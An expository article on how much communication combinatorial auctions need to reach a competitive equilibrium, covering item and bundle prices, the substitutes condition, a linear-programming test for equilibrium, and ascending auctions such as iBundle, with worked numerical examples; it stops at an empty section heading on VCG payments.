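# How much communication an auction needs to guarantee a competitive equilibrium

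## Items, bundles, prices and the measurement of communication

A combinatorial auction offers several different items and lets bidders bid on sets of items as well as on single ones. Governments use such auctions to sell radio spectrum licences, transport authorities to award bus routes, and large companies to buy trucking services. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) describes an early case, the sale of 70 residential plots in Alameda, California, in November 1922. The winning bids on single plots totalled $164,243.50, but after an appeal, a bid of $350,000 for the whole site won instead.

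Selling items one at a time is risky for a bidder who wants a set. An airline that buys a take-off slot also needs a landing slot at its destination, and if it wins only the take-off slot, it has paid for something it cannot use. Economists call this exposure risk. The seller could package the items beforehand, but does not know which packages the bidders want, and different bidders may want different ones.

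An auctioneer who wants the items to go where they are worth most needs information that only the bidders have, and with many items there is a great deal of it. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that, unless something is known in advance about the bidders' preferences, any procedure that always finds the best allocation needs an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. This includes procedures in which the auctioneer announces prices, the bidders reply with what they would buy, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until demand fits supply. Stating the result precisely requires a model of the auction and a way of counting messages.

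### The auction model

The auction has m items and n bidders. A bundle is any set of items, so there are 2^m bundles, including the empty one. Bidder i has a private valuation vᵢ, which gives the value in money, vᵢ(S), of each bundle S to that bidder. The empty bundle is worth nothing, and adding an item never lowers a bundle's value, since the bidder could throw the item away.

The model also assumes that a bidder's values do not depend on what other bidders know or receive. This is a simplification, because the value of spectrum, for example, depends partly on facts that matter to every bidder, such as population and the available technology (Parkes 2004, *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*).

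A bidder who gets bundle S at price p(S) has utility vᵢ(S) − p(S) and has no budget limit. An allocation gives each bidder a bundle, possibly empty, and gives no item to more than one bidder. Its surplus is the sum of the bidders' values for the bundles they receive. Surplus excludes payments because they only move money from bidders to the seller. An allocation is efficient if no other allocation has a higher surplus, but an efficient allocation need not be fair. Efficiency matters because money can change hands, so if another allocation had a higher surplus, those who gained from the switch could compensate those who lost and still come out ahead.

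The subject is difficult because items interact. If a mobile operator needs only one block of frequencies in a city, two licences for that city are substitutes, and the pair is worth less to the operator than the sum of their separate values. Licences for neighbouring regions can be complements, worth more together than apart, because customers travel. Parkes gives the example of a bidder in an American spectrum auction who must have lower Manhattan and wants as many of the adjoining licences as possible. Under an additive valuation, which lies between these cases, a bundle is worth exactly the sum of its items.

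Economists define substitutes more precisely in terms of prices. A bidder has a substitutes valuation if raising some prices never makes the bidder drop an item whose own price has not risen. An operator might value two regional licences at 10 together and at nothing separately. At a price of 4 each, the operator buys both, for a utility of 2. If the price of the first licence rises to 7, the pair costs 11 and the operator buys neither. This is not a substitutes valuation, because the operator dropped the second licence even though its price stayed at 4.

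### Kinds of price

The simplest prices are item prices, also called linear prices. Each item has one price, and a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices. With bundle prices, each bundle has its own price, which need not equal that sum. For example, the seller might ask 5 for one licence, 4 for another and 7 for both. Either kind of price can be anonymous, meaning the same for every bidder, or personalised, meaning it can differ between bidders.

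The choice matters here because of how many numbers each kind of list contains.

| Price list | Numbers in the list | With 10 items and 5 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous item prices | m | 10 |
| Personalised item prices | nm | 50 |
| Anonymous bundle prices | 2^m − 1 | 1,023 |
| Personalised bundle prices | n(2^m − 1) | 5,115 |

### Competitive equilibrium

A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation that fit each other. Write Sᵢ for the bundle that bidder i receives and pᵢ for the prices that bidder i faces, which are the same for everyone if prices are anonymous. Two conditions must hold:

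- **Bidders' choice.** No bidder would rather have another bundle at the prices: vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(T) − pᵢ(T) for every bidder i and every bundle T.
- **Seller's revenue.** The seller could not earn more at these prices from another allocation: Σ pᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ Σ pᵢ(Tᵢ) for every allocation T₁, …, Tₙ.

Without the second condition, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, since the auctioneer could set enormous prices and every bidder would be content to buy nothing. With anonymous item prices, the second condition means that every item with a positive price is sold. Such an equilibrium is called an item-price equilibrium, or Walrasian equilibrium, after the economist Léon Walras. With bundle prices, selling every item is not enough to meet the condition, because different ways of selling all the items can bring in different revenue, as Roughgarden (2018) notes in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity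 Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*.

Every equilibrium allocation is efficient. To prove it, compare the equilibrium allocation with any other allocation T₁, …, Tₙ:

1. By the bidders' condition, vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Tᵢ) − pᵢ(Tᵢ) for each bidder i.
2. Adding these up over all bidders gives Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ) − Σ pᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ Σ vᵢ(Tᵢ) − Σ pᵢ(Tᵢ).
3. Adding the seller's condition, Σ pᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ Σ pᵢ(Tᵢ), cancels the prices and leaves Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ Σ vᵢ(Tᵢ).

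Economists call this the First Welfare Theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the prices, so it covers all four kinds in the table. Each bidder can check the first condition against their own valuation, and anyone can check the second from the price list. By the theorem, prices that pass both checks prove to an outsider that the allocation is efficient. Prices that pass both checks for a given allocation are called its supporting prices.

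The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. With personalised bundle prices, one always exists, because the seller can charge each bidder exactly what each bundle is worth to them. Every bidder then gets zero utility from every bundle, so none prefers a different one, and the seller earns the most by choosing the allocation with the highest surplus. But the auctioneer must already know every valuation in full to set these prices.

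Item prices do much better in a small example where two operators, Alto and Brio, bid for two licences, North and South. Both operators have additive valuations. North is worth 6 to Alto and 4 to Brio, and South is worth 3 to Alto and 5 to Brio. The auctioneer sets a price of 5 for North and 4 for South.

| Bundle | Price | Value to Alto | Alto's utility | Value to Brio | Brio's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
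| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North | 5 | 6 | **1** | 4 | −1 |
| South | 4 | 3 | −1 | 5 | **1** |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

At these prices, Alto likes North best and Brio likes South best, so both licences sell, and the seller cannot earn more than 9. This is an equilibrium, with a surplus of 6 + 5 = 11. Giving both licences to either operator would yield a surplus of 9, and swapping them would yield 7.

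Any other prices from 4 to 6 for North and from 3 to 5 for South also work. With additive values, each item can be priced separately, and any price between the highest and second-highest values for it clears its market. Item prices are attractive because a few numbers can be enough, as here, where two prices take the place of two complete valuations. But for some combinations of substitutes and complements, no item prices clear the market.

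### Counting communication

In a sealed-bid auction for arbitrary valuations, each bidder must report all 2^m − 1 values. The table compares that number with m², a typical polynomial (a quantity that grows no faster than some fixed power of m), and shows how long a bidder would need to report the values at one per second.

| Items (m) | m² | Bundles (2^m − 1) | Time to state a value for each bundle |
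|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 31 | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 900 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years |

Each further item roughly doubles the number of bundles, so the number grows exponentially. At m = 30, a bidder has about a billion values to report. If each value takes 20 bits, enough for whole-dollar amounts up to about a million, the list fills 2.7 gigabytes. An ordinary internet connection can carry that, so Nisan and Segal go too far when they describe the billion numbers as beyond any machine as well as any human. At 60 items the same list would fill almost three billion gigabytes, but well before then the bidder would struggle to come up with the values. Parkes observes that an airline may have to solve a scheduling and marketing problem to value even one combination of landing slots.

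If values are whole numbers up to some limit, researchers measure communication by counting the bits that participants send. If values can be any real numbers, they count the real numbers sent and ignore discrete information, such as who gets which item. Counting real numbers needs a safeguard, because a sender can hide two numbers in one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.19 and 0.99 become 0.1999. A receiver who misreads this as 0.2000, an error of only 0.0001, decodes 0.20 and 0.00, so the second number is off by 0.99. Nisan and Segal rule out such encodings by requiring that a small error in a message cause only a small error in its meaning.

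A procedure's communication is measured by the most it uses on any combination of valuations. An auction that usually ends after three rounds but sometimes needs a million is counted as needing a million. This worst-case measure suits the question of what an auction can guarantee, but it is a poor guide to how much communication an auction typically uses. Parkes defends auctions with several rounds on the ground that they can stop early when the valuations are easy, whereas a sealed-bid auction that collects full valuations always needs the worst-case amount. An exponential lower bound means that every procedure needs exponentially many messages on some valuations, but those valuations may be rare or unlike those of real bidders.

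A procedure is usually considered practical if the communication it requires is polynomial in m, n and the number of bits per value. This standard is demanding because the valuations contain n(2^m − 1) numbers, and polynomial communication can convey only a tiny part of them when m is large. Computing time is a separate matter. Picking the best combination of bids can be computationally very hard even when the auctioneer holds all of them, but lower bounds on communication hold even if everyone has unlimited computing power.

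### Value queries and demand queries

Most multi-round auctions gather information through a few standard questions. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) compare several of them in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, and two recur throughout the literature.

A value query names a bundle and asks what it is worth. Asked about North and South together, Alto answers 9.

A demand query names prices and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. Suppose the auctioneer lowers South to 2, keeps North at 5 and asks Alto again. North alone gives Alto a utility of 1, South alone gives 1, and the pair gives 9 − 7 = 2, so Alto answers "both". Brio would still answer "South", with a utility of 3, and from the two answers the auctioneer learns that South is now too cheap. (If two bundles tie, a fixed rule decides which one the bidder names.)

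Alto's answer contains no amount of money, but it implies that no other bundle gives Alto a higher utility at those prices. With 30 items, this amounts to more than a billion inequalities about Alto's valuation. The answer takes at most one bit per item to mark what is in the bundle.

With m items, a demand query with item prices contains m numbers, but one with bundle prices may contain 2^m − 1. Blumrosen and Nisan's basic model counts either as a single query, so a low query count can hide an exponential amount of communication. They treat the length of the price list as a problem in its own right.

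### Truthful bidders

Real bidders may lie if they benefit from it. Alto, for example, might pretend to want less to keep prices down. Most results on communication assume that bidders answer every question truthfully, and the same assumption applies below unless stated otherwise. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) also treats communication and manipulation as separate challenges.

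Assuming that bidders cooperate makes impossibility results stronger. If perfectly cooperative bidders cannot find the efficient allocation with few messages, selfish bidders cannot either, because any auction that led selfish bidders to it could be turned into a procedure for cooperative bidders by writing the selfish bidders' strategies into the rules. The same assumption makes positive results weaker, because a procedure that works with truthful bidders still has to be checked with selfish ones before anyone uses it.

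Nisan and Segal describe a way to give bidders an incentive to follow the rules of an exactly efficient procedure, with little extra communication. When the procedure ends, each bidder reports the value of the bundle they received, and the auctioneer pays each bidder the sum of the others' reports. A bidder's own value plus this payment equals the total surplus, so every bidder wants to maximize the surplus, and following the rules does that. With n bidders, the payments add up to n − 1 times the surplus, but the auctioneer can recover money by charging participation fees that do not depend on the bidder's own answers.

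The repair is less secure when a procedure is only approximately efficient, because a bidder may then see a way to raise the surplus by departing from the rules. It is not yet known how much is lost in that case. According to Qiu and colleagues, polynomial communication with cooperative bidders and arbitrary valuations can guarantee on the order of 1/√m of the best surplus. The best known deterministic procedures that also make truth-telling worthwhile guarantee only about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. For m = 100 items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is a hundredth of the surplus instead of a tenth.

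## One price per item: what was known by 1999

The idea that a few prices can stand in for a great deal of private knowledge comes from the early twentieth-century debate over whether central planning could replace markets. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that people know too much about the "particular circumstances of time and place" to send it all to a planner, and that prices summarise this knowledge.

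Leonid Hurwicz, and then Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, formalized Hayek's argument by asking how much communication it takes to verify that an allocation is efficient. In a verification protocol, an announcer who knows everyone's preferences proposes an allocation and adds some numbers as proof. Each participant, knowing only their own preferences, accepts or rejects the announcement. If everyone accepts, an outsider must be able to conclude that the allocation is efficient. Supporting prices can serve as the proof.

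As Nisan and Segal recount, Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter showed that in a convex economy no protocol in a broad class can communicate fewer numbers than the price mechanism. James Jordan added in 1982 that the price mechanism is the only protocol that achieves this minimum while leaving nobody worse off than if they had stayed out.

These results rest on assumptions, including convexity, that can fail when items are indivisible. Convexity means that someone who likes two bundles equally likes any mixture of them, such as half of each, at least as much. With convex preferences, demand shifts gradually as prices change, so some prices make demand equal supply. But an airline can't use half a landing slot, and demand for indivisible items can jump. For example, the operator who needs both regional licences goes from buying two to buying none as their total price rises above 10.

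The theorems also cover only protocols that satisfy a continuity condition, which rules out messages about who gets which indivisible item. This leaves open whether some other procedure could find an efficient allocation of indivisible items without revealing any prices. The theorems concern exact efficiency, so they don't show how much communication an auctioneer could save by accepting a slightly lower surplus.

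### Rising prices when items are substitutes

Kelso and Crawford (1982), in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*, found a large class of markets with indivisible items in which an equilibrium exists. In their model, firms compete for workers, each firm may hire several workers, and each worker takes one job. In auction terms, the firms are bidders, the workers are items and the salaries are prices. An equilibrium exists if every firm regards the workers as substitutes.

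Suppose prices change from p to q and no item's price falls. Under the substitutes condition, for any bundle S that the bidder likes best at p, some best bundle at q must contain every item in S whose price did not change. This definition allows for ties between best bundles.

An auction version of the rising-price procedure runs as follows:

1. All prices start at zero, and nobody holds anything.
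2. The auctioneer asks a bidder for a best bundle, quoting the current price for items the bidder already holds and the current price plus a small increment ε for all others.
3. If the answer includes items the bidder does not hold, the bidder takes them, from another holder if necessary, and their prices rise by ε.
4. The auctioneer keeps asking the bidders in turn and stops when each one's best bundle is the bundle they hold.

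Suppose the price increment is 1 and the bidders are Alto and Brio, the operators with additive valuations, who decline any item that would gain them nothing. Alto takes North and South at 1 each. Brio then takes both at 2 each. Alto takes North back at 3 but declines South, which would also cost 3, exactly its value to Alto. Brio declines to pay 4 for North, so the procedure stops with North at 3 and South at 2.

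The allocation is efficient, but the prices are slightly too low. At a posted price of 3, Brio would buy North as well. The lowest exact equilibrium prices are 4 and 3, so each price is one increment short.

The substitutes condition matters because a bidder can lose part of a bundle to a rival. Between one question to a bidder and the next, prices rise only on items the bidder does not hold. The condition ensures that the bidder still wants the items it has left. Once a bidder takes an item, the item therefore always has a holder, so any item unsold at the end still has a price of zero.

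The procedure must end, because every purchase raises a price and no bidder pays more for an item than the full set is worth to them. At the end, no bidder could gain more than ε per item by switching to another bundle. Adding up these inequalities over all bidders, as in the proof of the First Welfare Theorem, shows that the total surplus is within mε of the maximum. If all values are whole numbers and ε is below 1/m, the allocation is exactly efficient.

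Letting ε shrink towards zero gives exact equilibrium prices. Because there are only finitely many allocations, at least one must keep recurring, and the prices that accompany it have a limit at which no bidder wants to switch.

Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, gave an equivalent test that does not involve changing prices. A valuation satisfies the substitutes condition exactly when, at any prices, a bidder whose bundle is not optimal can do better by adding one item, removing one or swapping one for another. Additive valuations pass, and so do those of bidders who can use only one item. The valuation of a bidder who needs a pair fails, because a bidder with nothing gains nothing by buying either item alone, even when the pair is worth more than it costs.

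Diminishing returns are necessary for the condition but not sufficient. For example, suppose an operator needs 20 units of capacity and values each unit at 1 up to that limit, so an extra licence never becomes more valuable as the operator's capacity grows. Two small licences supply 10 units each and a large one supplies 20. If the small licences cost 4 each and the large one costs 9, the operator buys the two small ones, for a utility of 12 instead of 11. If the price of one small licence then rises to 7, the utility of the pair falls to 9 and the operator switches to the large licence. This violates the condition because the operator drops the other small licence even though its price has not changed.

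### Two items that no item prices can clear

A market with two items, A and B, and two bidders is enough to show what can go wrong without the condition. Bidder 1 values the items at 3 together but at 0 separately. Bidder 2 values either item alone, or both together, at 2.

Giving both items to bidder 1 yields a surplus of 3, and every other allocation yields at most 2. Since every equilibrium is efficient, bidder 1 must receive both items in any equilibrium. Bidder 2 will be content with nothing only if A and B each cost at least 2. The pair would then cost at least 4, but bidder 1 will pay no more than 3, so no item-price equilibrium exists.

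Adjusting the prices only moves the problem around:

| Price of A | Price of B | Bidder 1 wants | Bidder 2 wants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both | Either one | Too much demand |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | Nothing | Either one | An item unsold at 1.6 |
| 0 | 1.6 | Both | A | Two bidders want A |
| 2 | 2 | Nothing | Nothing or either one | At least one item unsold at 2 |

Personalised bundle prices would support the efficient allocation, but the seller would have to price the pair separately from its parts. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2025), in *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, trace such examples to Claude Henry's 1970 work and to Kelso and Crawford. In their version, one person would pay $1 for an apple and a banana together, and another would pay $1 for either one.

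Gul and Stacchetti proved that, for any bidder who violates the substitutes condition, adding certain bidders who each want only one item leaves the auction without an item-price equilibrium.

Their construction starts from prices at which the bidder has a suboptimal bundle that no single addition, removal or swap improves. Bidder 1 is in this position when it has nothing and A and B cost 1 each, since the pair would yield a utility of 1 but either item alone would yield −1. The construction then replaces bidder 2 with three new bidders. One wants only A, another wants only B, and each values that item at 1.25. The third values either item at 5 but gains nothing from a second.

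The best allocation gives one item, say A, to the third newcomer and B to the bidder who wants only B, for a surplus of 6.25. In equilibrium, B can then cost at most 1.25. A can't cost more than B, because the third newcomer would then prefer B. The pair therefore costs at most 2.50, and bidder 1, who values it at 3, wants to buy it. The same argument applies with A and B exchanged, so no item prices support an equilibrium.

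Yang (2017), in *On the maximal domain theorem*, found a false claim in Gul and Stacchetti's proof and gave a different proof, so the theorem still holds.

### How far the converse reaches

A market that contains a violation can still have an equilibrium. If bidder 2 valued any non-empty bundle at 1 instead of 2, a price of 1.20 for each item would keep bidder 2 out, and bidder 1 would buy the pair for 2.40. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of equilibrium for any wider class of valuations that includes those of all bidders with a use for only one item.

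Classes that exclude some of those bidders may behave differently. With only two items, an item-price equilibrium always exists if all bidders regard them as complements. With three items, an equilibrium may not exist even if all bidders regard the items they want as complements. Suppose one bidder wants A and B, another wants B and C, and a third wants A and C. Each values the desired pair at 2 and anything less at 0. Only one of them can win, say the bidder who wants A and B. Item C is then unsold and must be free, so keeping the other two out requires prices of at least 2 for both A and B. The winner would have to pay at least 4 for a pair worth 2, so no item-price equilibrium exists.

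When items are considered singly, no bidder here treats two of them as substitutes while another treats them as complements. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym find such a conflict by repackaging the items. Suppose that B is sold only in a package with A, while A is also traded alone. Someone who wants B without A buys the package and sells the A. If the price of C rises, a bidder who uses B together with C wants less B, and so buys fewer packages and sells fewer units of A. That bidder's net demand for A therefore rises, as if A and C were substitutes, but A and C are complements for a bidder who uses those two together.

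The conflict disappears if C complements A only in combination with B, as might happen with licences for three regions in a row. Joseph Greenberg and Shlomo Weber showed in 1986 that an equilibrium then exists. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym prove that, when bidders want at most one unit of each item, consistency across all relevant packages guarantees an equilibrium. These include packages in which a bidder sells one item and buys another. Consistency is also necessary in nearly the same sense as the substitutes condition. Their result shows that item prices can clear more markets, but an auctioneer who knows nothing in advance about the valuations cannot rely on it.

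### A linear program that detects equilibrium

The theorems on substitutes concern whole classes of valuations. *Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 1997) gives an exact test for any given set of valuations. An item-price equilibrium exists exactly when making the items divisible would not raise the maximum surplus.

The test has a convenient form as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Let xᵢ(S) be the fraction of bundle S that goes to bidder i, for each non-empty bundle S. The program is to choose non-negative fractions that maximise

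Σᵢ Σ_S vᵢ(S) xᵢ(S)

subject to two sets of constraints:

- **Bidders.** Each bidder's fractions add up to at most 1: Σ_S xᵢ(S) ≤ 1 for every i.
- **Items.** Nobody hands out more than the whole of an item: the sum of xᵢ(S) over all bidders i and all bundles S that contain item j is at most 1, for every j.

An ordinary allocation has fractions that are all 0 or 1, so the fractional optimum is at least as high as the best surplus from whole bundles.

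Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual has a number pⱼ for each item and a number uᵢ for each bidder, none of them negative. The task is to minimise

Σᵢ uᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ

subject to uᵢ ≥ vᵢ(S) − Σ_{j∈S} pⱼ for every bidder i and every bundle S. The pⱼ are item prices. At given prices, the smallest permissible uᵢ is the utility of bidder i's best bundle.

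Both directions of the theorem follow from the equality of the two optimal values. Suppose first that prices p and bundles S₁, …, Sₙ form an equilibrium, and let uᵢ be bidder i's utility. All items with a positive price are sold, so the payments cancel and the dual total equals the surplus Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ). The surplus of a fractional allocation can't exceed a dual total, so no fractional allocation beats this whole one.

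Suppose that a whole allocation S₁, …, Sₙ achieves the fractional optimum, and take an optimal solution of the dual. Then Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ) = Σ uᵢ + Σ pⱼ. Each uᵢ is at least bidder i's utility from Sᵢ, and the sum of all prices is at least what the bidders pay. Because the totals are equal, all of these inequalities must be equalities. Every bidder therefore gets a best bundle at these prices, and every unsold item has a price of zero, so the allocation is an equilibrium.

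In the example with two bidders, the fractional optimum gives bidder 1 half of the pair AB, worth 1.5, and bidder 2 half of A and half of B as separate bundles, worth 1 + 1 = 2, for a total of 3.5. No fractional allocation can do better, because at prices of 1.5 per item, bidder 1's best utility is 0 and bidder 2's is 0.5, and adding the two prices gives 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.5. The best allocation of whole items is worth only 3, so there is no equilibrium.

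The gap of 0.5 is also the smallest total shortfall that item prices can leave. At 1.5 each, bidder 1 is content to buy the pair, but bidder 2 misses a gain of 0.5. Other prices can shift the shortfall to bidder 1 or to the seller, as unsold items, but cannot reduce the total. With the three bidders who each want a different pair, giving each bidder half of their pair yields a total of 3, against 2 for the best allocation without splitting.

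The program has n(2^m − 1) variables, but its dual has only n + m, and demand queries make it possible to solve the dual without listing every bundle. In *Why Prices Need Algorithms*, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen use this fact to prove that some markets have no item-price equilibrium, without constructing an example. If every market in a class had such an equilibrium, an efficient way to compute the bidders' demands would also give an efficient way to compute the best allocation. For additive valuations with a cap, like that of the operator who needs 20 units of capacity, finding the best allocation is harder than computing demands by standard measures. So unless P = NP, some markets with only such bidders have no item-price equilibrium.

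A seller who knows the valuations can sometimes avoid the problem by selling items in packages. If A and B are sold as one lot, any price from 2 to 3 sells it to bidder 1. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2013), in *Combinatorial Walrasian Equilibrium*, proved that for any valuations, the items can be packaged and each package priced so that every bidder gets their preferred selection and the sale achieves at least half of the maximum possible surplus. In one of their examples, no choice of packages achieves more than two thirds. They assume that the valuations are known, so the seller still needs to collect that information.

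### The simultaneous ascending auction

In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling spectrum licences in an auction format that Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had proposed. All licences are on sale at once, each with its own price, and bidders may bid on any of them. Prices rise on licences that more than one bidder wants, until no such licences remain. Governments have since used the format in dozens of spectrum auctions.

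Blumrosen and Nisan (2010), in *Informational limitations of ascending combinatorial auctions*, attribute much of the success of ascending auctions with one price per item to their simplicity. If bidders have substitutes valuations and bid truthfully, the theory that began with Kelso and Crawford implies that such an auction ends at an item-price equilibrium. But Lawrence Ausubel and colleagues found clear evidence that bidders in the American auctions valued neighbouring licences more highly together than apart. This removes the guarantee of an equilibrium, though it does not prove that any particular auction lacked one, since an equilibrium can still exist under some patterns of complements.

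Even when an equilibrium exists, rising prices can miss it. Sherstyuk, in *On competitive equilibria with common complementarities*, gives an example with three truthful bidders, each of whom values the pair at 20 more than the sum of its parts:

| Bidder | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 | 56 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 52 |

The efficient allocation gives both items to bidder 1, and prices of 38 for A and 20 for B support it. But in the auction all three bidders want the pair at first, so both prices rise together. Bidder 2 switches to A alone when the prices pass 20, and bidder 3 drops out when they reach 26. Only bidder 1 still wants B, so its price stops there, while bidders 1 and 2 bid A up to 34. The pair now costs 60, and bidder 1 gains nothing by buying it. The auction ends with A going to bidder 2 and B unsold, for a surplus of 36 instead of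 60. In any equilibrium A costs at least 36 and the pair at most 60, so B can cost at most 24. B's price passed 24 while bidder 3 was still competing, and under the rules it could not fall.

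## A price for every bundle: auctions of 1999 to 2002

Bundle prices can restore the missing equilibrium, but they may fail to if they are anonymous. In the earlier market, bidder 1 values A and B together at 3 and bidder 2 values any non-empty bundle at 2, so the pair should go to bidder 1. With anonymous prices, bidder 2 will be content with nothing only if A and B cost at least 2 each, and bidder 1 will pay at most 3 for the pair. The seller would then rather sell A and B separately, for 4 or more. No two buyers would pay those prices, but equilibrium still requires that no other allocation bring in more at the listed prices.

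Personalised prices solve the problem. The seller charges bidder 1 between 2 and 3 for AB and nothing for a single item, and charges bidder 2 the same price of 2 for either item or the pair. Bidder 1 is willing to buy the pair, and bidder 2 gains nothing by buying. The seller earns at least 2 from bidder 1, and no other allocation brings in more than 2.

An equilibrium of this kind always exists, because setting each bidder's prices equal to that bidder's own values produces one. Bikhchandani and Ostroy (2002), in *The Package Assignment Model*, derived such prices from a larger version of the linear program that detects item-price equilibria. The larger program has a weight for every possible allocation, with the weights adding up to at most 1. A bidder's fraction of a bundle can't exceed the total weight of the allocations that give the bidder exactly that bundle. Every fractional solution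 is then a mixture of whole allocations, so its surplus is at most a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the surplus of the best one. The dual has a price for each bidder and bundle, and its optimal solutions are supporting prices.

In the AB market, the fractional solution worth 3.5 gave bidder 1 half of the pair and gave bidder 2 half of A and half of B as separate bundles. No mixture of allocations can reproduce this. Bidder 1 would have the pair half of the time, and in the other half bidder 2 would have to get both items and value them at 2 each, although together they are worth only 2 to bidder 2. Anonymous bundle prices come from a program that puts weights on the ways to divide up the items, regardless of who gets which part. That program still counts A and B as separate bundles worth 2 each to bidder 2, so the optimum stays at 3.5.

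### When anonymous bundle prices are enough

Parkes proved that anonymous bundle prices suffice if every valuation is superadditive, as Blumrosen and Nisan report. A valuation is superadditive if two bundles with no item in common are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. One set of prices that works charges, for each bundle, the highest value that any bidder puts on it:

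1. In an efficient allocation, each winner values their bundle at least as highly as anyone else does. Otherwise the auctioneer could move the bundle to a bidder who values it more, and superadditivity ensures that this bidder would gain at least its full value on top of what they already hold.
2. Each winner therefore pays exactly what the bundle is worth to them. No bundle gives anyone a positive utility, so nobody wants to switch.
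3. The seller's revenue equals the best surplus. Dividing the items differently can't bring in more, because giving each part to the bidder who values it most would create at least as much surplus as the prices add up to.

The three bidders who each want a different pair from A, B and C have superadditive valuations. No item prices clear their market, but it clears when each pair costs 2, all three items together cost 2 and a single item is free. Bidder 2 in the AB market does not have a superadditive valuation, because this bidder values A and B at 2 each but the two together at only 2.

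A bidder who must have lower Manhattan and wants adjoining licences too also fits the condition, since any two bundles that the bidder values overlap. But Blumrosen and Nisan consider it unlikely in most settings that all bidders would be so alike, since some may regard items as substitutes and others as complements.

### Losers raise their bids

Parkes (1999), in *iBundle*, proposed an auction that searches for bundle prices by raising them, and Parkes and Lyle Ungar developed it further in 2000. The version with personalised prices runs as follows:

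1. Each bidder has a personal price list, on which every bundle starts at zero.
2. Each bidder bids the listed price for the bundles they like best. The auctioneer can accept at most one bid from each bidder, and provisional winners must repeat their winning bids.
3. The auctioneer picks the compatible bids with the highest total. They form the provisional allocation. If there is a tie, the previous allocation stands.
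4. For each bidder who won nothing, the prices of the bundles they have just bid for rise by an increment ε.
5. The auction ends when everyone who is still bidding has won a bundle. Winners pay what they bid.

Bidders bid straightforwardly if they always bid for all their best bundles at the current prices and leave once every bundle costs more than it is worth to them. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) analysed a closely related auction. In its proxy version, each bidder reports a valuation to an agent, which bids straightforwardly for the bidder. Whenever the bidder is not a provisional winner, the agent makes the most profitable new bid. The auctioneer considers all bids from current and past rounds, and the auction ends when no agent wants to bid again. According to Parkes, iBundle with personalised prices follows the same course as the proxy auction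 if its bidders bid straightforwardly.

In the AB market with an increment of 1, suppose that bidder 1 wins the opening tie:

| Round | Bidder 1's bid for AB | Bidder 2's bid for A, B or AB | Provisional winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Bidder 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Bidder 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Bidder 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Bidder 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Bidder 1 |
| 6 | 2 | None | Bidder 1 |

After round 5, bidder 2's prices rise to 3, so bidder 2 leaves. Bidder 1 gets the pair for 2, which is an equilibrium price. If bidder 2 had won the opening tie, bidder 1 would have paid 3, also an equilibrium price.

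To see why the end point is efficient for any valuations, let uᵢ be the highest utility that bidder i can get at their current prices. It starts at the value of the full set of items and falls by ε each time the bidder loses. Apart from small errors due to the increment, bundle S costs bidder i

max(0, vᵢ(S) − uᵢ).

Every bundle with a positive price therefore gives the bidder the same utility, uᵢ, and the bidder is bidding for it. So provisional winners always hold one of their best bundles. Because any bundle without a bid is free, the auctioneer who picks the best combination of bids also picks the allocation with the highest revenue at the listed prices. Only losing bidders can be dissatisfied, and the auction ends when none of them wants to buy anything. Both equilibrium conditions then hold, and the First Welfare Theorem implies that the allocation is efficient.

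For a positive increment ε, Parkes bounds the lost surplus at 3ε times the number of items or bidders, whichever is smaller. If all values are whole numbers and this bound is below 1, the allocation is exactly efficient.

iBundle also has a version with anonymous bundle prices. Its guarantee requires that no losing bidder ever bid for two bundles with no item in common. Bidder 2 breaks this condition by bidding for A and for B.

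Ausubel and Milgrom's *Ascending Proxy Auctions* gives another argument for the proxy auction, which is that its outcome is in the core. This means that the seller and a group of bidders cannot make a deal that the seller strictly prefers to the outcome and that leaves none of those bidders worse off. If such a deal existed, the auctioneer would have chosen the bids it needs, because by the end each agent has already made every bid that its bidder likes at least as much as the final result. According to Lamy's *Ascending auctions* (2009), Bikhchandani and Ostroy proved that the core contains exactly the utilities and revenues that competitive equilibria with personalised bundle prices can produce.

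Bidding for bundles also prevents the failure in the earlier three-bidder example, where the price of B rose too far and B went unsold. The bidder who values the pair at 60 can bid on the pair without having to outbid a rival on A alone. The highest competing offer is 56, so this bidder wins both items for about 56, and the surplus is 60 instead of 36.

### VCG payments and universal prices

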